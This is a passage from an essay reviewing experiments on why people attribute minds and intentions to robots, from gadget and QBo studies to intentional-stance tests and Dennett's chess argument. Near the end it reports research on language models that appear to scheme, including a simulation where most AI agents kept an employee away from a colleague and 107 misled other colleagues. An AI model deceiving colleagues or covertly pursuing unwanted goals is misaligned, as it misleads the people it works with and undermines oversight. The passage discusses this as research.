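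The theory predicts that people will humanize unpredictable machines more than predictable ones, which follows from combining the first and last of these needs and habits. Suppose a kitchen robot sometimes picks up the soup and sometimes the tomato sauce. A person who wants to know what it will do tomorrow doesn't know how its network works, but does know a lot about people. They can at least guess that the robot "prefers the sauce when the soup is at the back" and use that guess to make a forecast. If the robot always picked up the soup, they would have less need of such a guess.

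Waytz and colleagues add in a footnote that the thing must be able to bring a human being to mind, and that people may use another concept instead if it fits better. Nobody can predict the next ball from a lottery machine, but people already have the idea of chance to explain it. This fits Turing's remark that the behaviour must also seem to have a plan behind it.

The theory also differs slightly from the claim that opacity makes people see a mind. In the theory, unpredictability gives people a reason to want an explanation, and opacity matters because it leaves them without one that competes with a mind. The two can occur separately. Most people know where a lift will stop, though they couldn't explain how its controller works. They could explain how a lottery machine works but couldn't predict which numbers it will draw. An experiment that varies only a machine's predictability can't settle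 what opacity does.

Experimenters also have to keep unpredictability apart from several other things that could make a robot seem to have intentions.

| What could matter | Example with the soup robot |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | nobody watching can tell which can it will pick up |
| Variability | it always picks up the soup, but takes two seconds one time and three the next |
| An apparent goal | it reaches around a bottle to get to the soup |
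| Human form | it has a head and two hands |
| Belief about who is in control | the onlooker thinks someone is steering it from another room |

### Dogs, marbles and gadgets

Some early experiments fitted the prediction but didn't rule out other explanations. In one, people rated a relatively unpredictable dog as more human-like than a predictable one, for example in having a conscious will. Waytz and colleagues point out that the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were. In another experiment, people who had no control over a set of moving marbles used more intentional language about them than people who had control. But the researchers only counted words, and the people without control may have had more to say.

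Waytz and colleagues ran six studies, four of them on uncertainty and unpredictability. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) describes their gadget experiment, in which people read about gadgets that did their jobs either predictably or unpredictably. People humanized the unpredictable gadgets significantly more. Brain scans showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds.

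In the fifth study, Waytz and colleagues gave people an incentive to predict accurately what something would do, and this also increased anthropomorphism. Because an incentive changes the observer's motives and not the machine, the result suggests that an engineer who urgently needs to know what a robot will do next might be more inclined to see a mind in it than a passer-by would. In the sixth study, humanizing something made it seem more predictable and understandable. People may feel this way even if their predictions get no better.

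These are the strongest results in favour of the theory, but reading about a gadget is very different from watching a robot. Some answers may also reflect a figure of speech, since people say that an unreliable printer "has a mind of its own" when they only mean that it is unreliable. If neither kind of description explained how the gadget worked, both were equally opaque, and the difference between them would be evidence only about unpredictability.

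Under the theory, uncertainty should increase anthropomorphism, which should in turn reduce the feeling of uncertainty, so a simple correlation between the two can't test it. Roberts and colleagues asked 289 people in the United Kingdom about the coronavirus pandemic and found that those who anthropomorphized more were less uncertain about how it would develop. A positive correlation could also have fit the theory. Only experiments that change one of the two and measure the other can separate the effects.

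Harm may matter as well as surprise. Waytz and colleagues mention experiments from 2009 in which people were more likely to blame an intentional agent for events that were negative or unexpected. A robot kicking a child in front of a crowd is both negative and unexpected. The viewer who wrote that the robot in Urumqi "knew exactly what it was doing" might not have written that about an equally unexpected but harmless wave of the hand.

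### A robot that copies or moves at random

Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, used a real robot to test whether people humanize a robot more when it is unpredictable or when it moves the way they do. The robot, QBo, is about 46 cm tall and has wheels, no arms and a round head with two webcams for eyes.

The analysis covered 53 people, who each attended two sessions a week apart. In one group, the participant moved their head and the robot either copied the movements or made random ones. In the other group, the robot always moved its head at random, and the participant either copied it or avoided copying it. Participants then filled in two questionnaires about whether the robot had things like intentions, free will and feelings. The table shows the average scores, with the possible range in brackets.

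| Who led | What the follower did | Robot predictable? | Movements alike? | Short questionnaire (5–35) | Long questionnaire (10–70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| participant | robot copied | yes | yes | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| participant | robot moved at random | no | no | 8.8 | 28.6 |
| robot | participant copied | no | yes | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| robot | participant avoided copying | no | no | 9.0 | 28.2 |

If unpredictability matters, the scores in the second row should be higher than those in the first. They are, but by so little that chance could easily explain the difference. It is unlikely that two real effects cancelled out. A robot that copies someone is both more predictable and more similar to that person, but in the last two rows, where the robot was always unpredictable and only the similarity changed, the scores were almost the same.

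Heijnen and colleagues conclude that either their design was unsuitable or moving in synchrony has no effect. The experiment was too small to tell which. They had planned for a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 52 people to detect. But only the 27 people who led the movements experienced both a predictable and an unpredictable robot, so the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference that size. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only about 1.7 to 2 times as likely under models without an effect as under models with one.

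The QBo experiment shows that making a real robot unpredictable doesn't reliably produce a large effect. It isn't a failed replication of the gadget study, which used written descriptions and no robot. One possible reason for the result is that participants knew in general terms what the robot would do, because the researchers told them it would copy them or avoid copying them. Another is that the random head movements had no apparent goal. On the short questionnaire, the average answer to each question was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most people saw very little mind in QBo however it moved. Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles, which seemed to chase and escape from each other, prompted far richer descriptions. The measures are too different for a strict comparison, but Turing's remark about an underlying plan would lead us to expect this contrast.

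Differences between observers mattered more than how the robot moved. People who generally attribute minds to animals, machines and nature also attributed more of a mind to QBo, with correlations of about 0.6 on the short questionnaire and 0.4 on the long one. Scores on the long questionnaire fell in the second session, especially among people whose first session was the one without copying. Familiarity may make a robot seem less human, but people may also answer the same questions differently the second time.

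Two indirect measures didn't show a clear effect of unpredictability either. In one, participants could share money with the robot, and on average they offered it between 24% and 33%. In the other, the robot and the participant sat at the same screen and each responded to squares of one colour. Participants took about 15 milliseconds longer when the square appeared on the robot's side, which Heijnen and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants took the robot into account. But other researchers have found a similar delay when the partner was a wooden hand or a waving cat figurine, so the delay is a poor measure of whether people see a mind.

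This experiment also doesn't show how variable timing affects whether people see intention. QBo's head movements were random, but its head always turned at the same speed, and in the task with the squares the robot always responded after the same delay. Human movement isn't this regular. A robot could therefore be hard to predict and still look mechanical, or be easy to predict and have slightly uneven timing, as a person does.

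### Faces, bodies and brain scans

Phillips and de Visser (2026) argue in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* that researchers often confuse a robot's humanlike design with anthropomorphism, which happens in the person looking at it. They also argue that robots described as "humanoid" can have very different features. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches, and one person may think it is frightened while another thinks it is being polite. The robot's form may prompt both to look for a human explanation, but it doesn't determine which one they choose.

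They also write that people generally attribute more human qualities to robots that look more human. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, found a more complicated pattern. They blended a photograph of a mechanical robot head into one of a humanoid robot head, and then into a human face, in steps of 10%. In an online survey, 160 people rated each picture on five questions, such as whether it looked alive and whether it would feel pain if it fell. The ratings hardly changed between the mechanical and the humanoid robot, but rose sharply once the pictures contained human features.

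The flat part of this curve is more relevant to robots, because in the rising part people may have recognised a person in the photograph and reasonably said that the person could feel pain. The experiment used still pictures of heads, so it doesn't show whether a humanoid body makes a difference once a robot starts moving.

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, used a game in which the behaviour was the same for every partner. Twenty young men lay in a brain scanner and played against what they believed were four opponents:

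- an ordinary computer
- a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons
- BARTHOC Jr., a robot that looks like a five-year-old child from the waist up
- a man

In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate. If both did, they got 20 points each, and if neither did, they got nothing. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 points and the other got 20. To do well, a player had to guess what the opponent would do. All four opponents' choices came from a random sequence, but none of the participants realised this.

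The more human the opponent, the more fun the participants said they had and the more intelligent they thought it was. Activity also increased in two brain regions that people use when thinking about other minds. One participant complained while practising against BARTHOC that it "always knows what I am playing". BARTHOC's moves were a random sequence, but the game presented them as the choices of an opponent with something to win.

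Krach and colleagues attribute the differences to appearance, because the choices were random in every case. But during breaks in the practice session, BARTHOC turned towards whoever was playing, while the Lego arms only pressed buttons. The participants may have responded to this apparent attention as well as to BARTHOC's face.

Their results also fit an uneven increase from one machine to the next. In the parietal region on the right side of the brain, the active area measured 664 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) for the computer, 1,123 for the Lego arms, 1,206 for BARTHOC and 2,602 for the man. The area barely grew between the two robots and then more than doubled for the human. The size of an active area is a rough measure, but this looks a lot like the pattern in the ratings of faces. The regions also respond to eye movements and help people tell their own actions from those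 of others, so activity there doesn't prove that the participants believed a machine had intentions.

### Who people think is in control

During the scans, participants saw only a picture of each opponent for two seconds, followed by the scores. The man therefore differed from the machines mostly in the participants' belief that a person was choosing. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, varied this belief separately from the robot's form. They showed 99 students one of two videos in which a robot demonstrates what it can do and chats about college football. The robot was either Nao, a small humanoid, or PeopleBot, a taller machine that looks much less human. Both robots used the same script and voice. Before the video, half of the students heard that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted on its own, and half heard that a person was controlling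 it from another room.

Crowell and colleagues expected students to see more human qualities in the humanoid robot and in the autonomous one, but found the opposite. Students ranked human traits as more applicable to PeopleBot than to the humanoid one, and they attributed more social qualities, such as being friendly or rude, to the remote-controlled robot than to the autonomous one. Both effects were modest, each accounting for about 6% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

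The ranking method probably produced the result for form. Students had to rank 14 adjectives, seven for human traits such as "thoughtful" and "jealous" and seven for behaviour such as "agile" and "energetic". Ranking "agile" higher for Nao than for PeopleBot could push "thoughtful" down Nao's list, even if students thought both robots were equally thoughtful. When students instead marked each adjective as true or false on a separate checklist, form made no significant difference to the human traits. Crowell and colleagues offer a different explanation for the ranking result, suggesting that Nao's small size made it seem like a toy.

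The result for control is easier to believe, because the checklist didn't force students to trade one quality for another. Crowell and colleagues think the students were describing the person operating the robot, in which case the students weren't anthropomorphizing the machine. Someone who knows that an operator is steering a robot can be right to see intention in a kick, as long as they attribute that intention to the operator.

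Other experiments also changed what people believed about a robot without changing its behaviour. Martini and colleagues describe one in which people were more willing to follow a robot's gaze if they thought a human rather than a program controlled its eye movements. Heijnen and colleagues mention another that used the task with the coloured squares. The robot's position had a larger effect on people's reaction times when the researchers described its programming as "biologically inspired" and autonomous than when they called it "purely deterministic".

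That last comparison comes close to testing the effect of opacity, since only the description of the machine changed. However, people who are told that a robot is "deterministic" still don't know how it works, and the word could make the robot seem less human just because it sounds mechanical. The comparison also relies on the measure on which a waving cat can have the same effect as a partner.

### What these experiments leave open about learned robots

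None of these experiments used a robot controlled by a learned policy. Heider and Simmel moved their shapes by hand, the gadgets existed only in descriptions, QBo copied people or moved at random, and the robots in the football videos followed a script. This made it easier to change one thing at a time, but none of the machines combined the features an onlooker sees in a system like π0.7.

A policy trained on demonstrations appears to pursue a goal, may take a different route each time, and moves in ways it has learned from people. Heijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people humanize a robot more when it moves at close to human speed. A learned robot may even copy an operator's pause before pulling a drawer open, and an onlooker who sees something human in that pause would be partly right, since it came from a person. Experiments with random or scripted movements can't show how people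 respond to these three traits together.

Researchers could test the opacity claim with recordings of a learned robot putting soup in a basket. Some viewers would see it take the same route every time, and others a different route each time. Half of each group would first read a clear explanation of how the controller works. Comparing about 100 viewers who had read the explanation with 100 who hadn't would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

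If opacity itself makes people see intention, viewers who read an explanation of the robot should see less intention than viewers who watch the same recordings without one. Researchers would also need to ask both groups what the robot will do next, because an explanation might make its behaviour easier to predict as well as to understand. If the explanation improved viewers' predictions, a drop in perceived intention could come from either better prediction or better understanding.

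## How people explain robots, and whether the explanations predict

If someone says that a robot moved because it wants the soup, they also imply something about what it will do next. Psychologists have collected many such explanations, but they have mostly studied which words people choose and seldom whether those words lead to correct predictions.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs and a slider from 0 (complete preference for a mechanical explanation, such as motor calibration) to 100 (complete preference for a mental one, such as curiosity).

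The average score was 40.7, slightly on the mechanical side, but the averages for individual stories ranged from 10.1 to 78.2. People also tended to move the slider towards one end or the other. The overall average therefore mostly reflects a mix of mechanical and mental answers rather than widespread indecision.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. Part of their evidence is that the average score differs significantly from 0. This is weak evidence, because no score can fall below 0 and a few careless movements of the slider would raise the average above it. The averages near 70 or 80 for some stories are much better evidence.

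The study can't show whether people explain robots differently from how they explain humans. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it strange to read about a person in mechanical terms. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (Wykowska, 2020) nevertheless describes the study as comparing a robot with a human.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the same stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that people answered most consistently. The average score was 50.8 for stories in which iCub interacts with a person and 30.6 for stories in which it is alone. Averaging the 2019 scores in the same way gives a similar gap, about 50 for the 13 stories with people in them and 35 for the other 21.

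The participants presumably knew no more about iCub's workings in one story than in another, so opacity can't explain this gap. The presence of a person might explain it, but each story also had its own pair of explanations, and some mental explanations may have been more convincing than others.

### The same behaviour from a person and a robot

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 students eight kitchen scenes, each with a photograph and a caption such as "Ellis mops the floor" or "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated each behaviour from 1 to 7.

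| Average rating | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, all eight behaviours | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Intentional, four good behaviours | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Intentional, four bad behaviours* | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Under Ellis's control, all eight | 4.61 | 4.08 |

\* Calculated from the two rows above.

The averages in the first row are nearly identical, but they combine two small differences in opposite directions. People rated good behaviour as slightly more intentional when the human did it and bad behaviour as slightly more intentional when the robot did it, though the second difference could be due to chance. Thellman and colleagues contradict themselves about the bad behaviours. In their results section, they report that the robot's ratings were lower for three of the four, but in their discussion they report that the ratings were higher, which fits the averages.

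The students also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including goals and personality traits. Most of these ratings didn't differ significantly between the human and the robot. But with about 45 people in each group, the study would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so there may be real differences that it didn't detect.

The captions are a bigger problem. One was "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner". Lying is intentional by definition, so a student who accepts the caption has little choice about how to rate the behaviour. The study shows that people can apply the same psychological vocabulary to a robot when someone else has already used it. An onlooker in a kitchen has no caption and must decide whether the arm is avoiding the bottle or just moving past it.

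### Explanations in people's own words

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) let participants use their own words. According to Wykowska, they also found that people describe a robot's behaviour much as they would a human's, particularly when describing intentions.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people in the United Kingdom what explanation they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots and explained ten chores, which gave 1,800 explanations. The researchers sorted these into mental ones, which imply that the robot thinks, perceives, wants, feels or chooses, and non-mental ones, such as "Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks".

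| Robot | Human-likeness (0–100) | Mental explanations |
|---|---|---|
| HSR, a machine with one arm and a gripper | 9.85 | 64% |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 45.92 | 72% |
| Nadine, a lifelike copy of a woman | 96.95 | 74% |

Appearance made a modest difference, and people gave mostly mental explanations even for the least human-like robot. But the rules for classing an explanation as mental were broad. "The fridge was empty" counted because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implies a desire. Someone could say that a thermostat turned on the heating because the room was cold, without believing that thermostats perceive anything. The percentages are better read as upper limits on how often people believed the robots had mental states.

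Only two of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a choice between alternatives, and four mentioned a feeling. Most people in this study explained the chores by what the robot wanted or knew, without suggesting that it had considered doing anything else. They may have thought it had without writing so, since people rarely list the alternatives when they explain why someone watered a plant. Still, a mention of a goal is poor evidence that the speaker thinks the robot has judgment.

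People are much more reluctant to attribute a mind to a robot when researchers ask them about it directly. In the survey by Martini and colleagues, ratings of mind were hardly higher for a humanoid robot head than for a mechanical one. Kopecka and Such suggest that people attribute minds to robots automatically, which shows in the wording of their explanations, but hold back when a direct question makes them think about it.

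Some evidence suggests that people do not automatically see minds in machines. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Levin and colleagues in which people predicted what humans and machines would do. Those who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between the two than those who took longer. If seeing a mind were automatic and restraint took effort, those who answered quickly should have distinguished less.

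A simpler reason the measures disagree is that their questions are about different things. "Would it feel pain if it fell?" is about what the robot is, while "Why did it water the plant?" calls for a reason, and the shortest useful answer names a purpose. A person can consistently answer "no" to the first and "to keep the plant healthy" to the second.

### Watching a robot learn

Most of these studies used still pictures or written descriptions, which don't show how a robot's behaviour changes over time. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), people watched videos of simulated agents learning by reinforcement. Nine people gave interviews and another 34 filled in a questionnaire. The questionnaire study used two agents, an arm that had to push a box of medicine to a patient and a cleaning robot that had to collect dirt, avoid vases and find the exit.

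The cleaning robot used a simple method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number for every move from every tile of the floor, and updates the number after each move:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value on the next tile − old value)

Here α sets how fast the values change and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a move to the right has a value of 0.2 and brings no immediate reward, but the best move from the next tile has a value of 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new value is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.46. With training, moves that lead towards a reward get higher values, and the robot picks them more often.

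Observers described the agents in terms of goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Hilpert and colleagues sorted these inferences by theme but didn't score their accuracy. The algorithm is fully known, so anyone can check some of the inferences about the cleaning robot and a similar agent in the interviews.

| Observer's inference | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| it has memorised which tiles to avoid | roughly right: moves onto those tiles have low values |
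| it is thinking about whether it can take the third row | it compares the values of the moves from its current tile and doesn't plan a route |
| it divided the room into four quadrants | it stores separate values for each tile and has no quadrants |
| it wants to reach the exit as safely as possible | the reward doesn't include safety, though a fall costs the agent its chance of reaching the exit |

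We can't estimate an accuracy rate from these four examples, but they suggest that observers can be right about what an agent has learned and still be wrong about how it decides.

The observers judged the robots' progress well. Early on they rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner, and later they rated the arm higher, which matched the agents' reward curves. Nobody asked them to predict a robot's next move, so the ratings don't show whether they could have.

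The questionnaire study is also weak evidence that people can infer a robot's goals from its movements. The participants read a description of the task and its rewards before watching, and one question asked what goals the robot had. Some still answered that the robot had no goal in mind or wasn't making decisions.

### Dennett's argument from prediction

Dennett wouldn't have worried that the cleaning robot has no quadrants in its table, as long as the description helped someone predict where it would go. His own example, which Thellman and colleagues quote, is a chess computer. An opponent could try to predict its next move in any of three ways:

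- from the physical state of its circuits (the physical stance)
- from its program (the design stance)
- by assuming that it wants to win and working out its best move (the intentional stance)

Dennett thought that people could not predict the best chess programs from their circuits, which contain far too many variables, or from their design, which had become "too complex for even their own designers". That leaves the intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and he thought its results justified using it. He also held that a system really has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour this way, and that there is no further hidden fact to discover.

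In chess, when a position has only one winning move, a player who finds it can predict a strong machine's reply without having seen its code. This prediction depends on the machine playing well and on the rules defining what counts as winning. A weak machine may overlook the winning move, and then the prediction will be wrong.

Most learned robots are harder to predict from a goal, because engineers trained them to reproduce demonstrated movements rather than to get the soup by any means that works. In a familiar kitchen, reproducing those movements gets the soup, so an onlooker who assumes that the robot wants the soup will usually predict its behaviour correctly. In an unfamiliar kitchen, where a designer most needs a forecast, the movements may not get the soup, and the same assumption may lead to a wrong prediction.

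In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute object to concluding that a system has a mental state because people describe its behaviour in mental terms. They write about language models that appear to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that people don't want them to have. They compare research on these models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

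The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In Nim's longest "sentence", he used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Someone who wrote "Nim wants the orange" could have predicted that he would keep signing until he got it. Calling the signs a sentence added a claim about grammar that the evidence didn't support.

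Summerfield and colleagues therefore ask researchers to use control conditions, spell out the more mundane explanations, and avoid mental language that the evidence doesn't justify. They don't rule out that AI systems may scheme.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) replied to this objection in *Trilemma*. They had AI agents assign staff to tasks in a simulated company. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague called Bob. Taraz and colleagues argue that an observer who attributes a goal to such an agent after the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't. They say this usually held in their experiments, and they make no claim about the agents' mental states.

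They give no forecasting scores to support this, and their own results show why scores are needed. Of the 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, so someone who predicted this every time, without watching the first half of any run, would have been right in 96% of cases. To show that attributing a goal helps prediction, an observer would have to beat that figure or predict something that varied more, such as which of the 135 agents would mislead their colleagues (107 did).

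The objection and the reply are compatible, because an observer can use "it wants to avoid Bob" to make forecasts while leaving open whether the agent wants anything. The two conflict only for someone who agrees with Dennett that having a desire just means being reliably predictable as if one had it. Even on that view, reliable predictions about one kind of staff meeting would not be enough, because the predictions have to hold across a wide range of situations.

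### Can a calculation be a judgment?

Some critics think that whether a machine has judgment doesn't depend on how well the word helps people predict its behaviour. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's own sentences back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a machine can decide, because a decision can follow from a rule, but that choosing takes judgment, which draws on values and on the experience of living a human life. He also argued that people shouldn't give certain tasks, such as those of a judge, to a computer even if it could perform them.

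The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a somewhat different distinction, between "reckoning" and judgment, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what current systems do reckoning, which is calculation with representations, however skilful. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. Someone with judgment cares whether there really is a can on the table, and stops believing there is one if the table turns out to be empty. Smith doesn't rule out that a machine could someday do this.

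A functionalist would answer that a process can be both calculation and judgment. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Neurons also follow physical laws, and we don't conclude from this that people can't judge. To decide whether a robot judges, a functionalist would ask whether something in it compares possible actions, changes the outcome in response to relevant new evidence, and detects its own mistakes.

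The functionalist answer works well against the claim that a machine can't judge because it calculates. It works less well against Weizenbaum's claim about which decisions people should delegate, because that claim is moral and doesn't depend on what the machine can do. Smith and the functionalist disagree less than they seem to. Both would want to know what the robot does when the world doesn't match its representation, and a designer can find that out.

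### When the can is no longer there

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the soup, closes its gripper on empty air and carries on towards the basket, much as one of Zhou and colleagues' robots closed its gripper where a bottle used to stand. One onlooker says the robot wants the soup and missed, while another says it is repeating a learned position. Both explanations fit all the earlier successful runs equally well, so the onlookers can only test them against each other in scenes where the explanations predict different movements.

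| Scene | "It wants the soup" | "It replays a position" |
|---|---|---|
| soup in its usual place | picks up the soup | picks up the soup |
| soup 15 cm to the left, usual place empty | reaches left | closes on empty air |
| soup 15 cm to the left, tomato sauce in the usual place | reaches left | picks up the sauce |
| no soup on the table | searches or stops | closes on empty air |

Some scenes distinguish the two explanations far better than others. Suppose an onlooker considers the explanations equally likely, and expects the robot to reach left in the second scene 90% of the time if it wants the soup and 10% of the time if it replays a position. A single reach to the old place then makes the replay explanation nine times as likely as the other, while a hundred successes with the soup in its usual place wouldn't change the odds, because both explanations predict them equally well.

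Someone could defend the first explanation by saying that the robot wants the soup but falsely believes it is still in the old place. In a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand Sally's mistake expect her to look in the basket. But Sally didn't see the marble move, whereas the robot's cameras show the soup in its new position. Dennett's method assigns a system the beliefs it ought to have given its situation, and this robot ought to believe that the soup is on the left.

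With the false belief added, "it wants the soup" predicts the same first movement as "it replays a position", but the two explanations predict different second attempts. A robot that wants the soup should notice that its gripper is empty and look elsewhere, while one that replays a position should carry on to the basket or close on the same spot again. The second attempt also tests for the kind of correction that Smith associates with judgment, though passing this test wouldn't show that the robot cares about anything.

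Levin and colleagues used a similar test to study onlookers. According to Baker and colleagues, participants read that an agent had picked one of two objects and that the objects had then swapped places. They had to predict whether the agent would next choose the same object or the same place. They made very different predictions for a human than for a robot or a computer, and giving the robot a human form didn't make them expect it to follow the object. They expected more goal-directed behaviour from the robot only after paying close attention as it made a series of choices between two objects. People can therefore set aside talk of what a robot wants when they have to predict what it will do. Showing them scenes that a real robot had already attempted would show how often their predictions are right.

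Neither explanation fits real robots in every case. The π0.5 on Grant and colleagues' real arm reached for a moved object, but the one in Zhou and colleagues' tests never succeeded when the object was beyond a certain distance from its usual place. A designer might predict the behaviour better with a simpler description, such as "it follows the can for a short distance and otherwise goes to the usual place", but would have to measure that distance for the particular robot.

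A robot that follows the can of soup everywhere may just be steering towards wherever the can appears in its camera image, like a Braitenberg vehicle with a better sensor, rather than wanting it in any richer sense. To test this, someone could put the can in a drawer while the robot's cameras are on it, then close the drawer. A robot that only steers towards the can in the image would then have nothing to steer towards. If the robot opens the drawer, and nothing like this was in its training data, "it wants the soup" will have predicted something that the simpler explanation did not.
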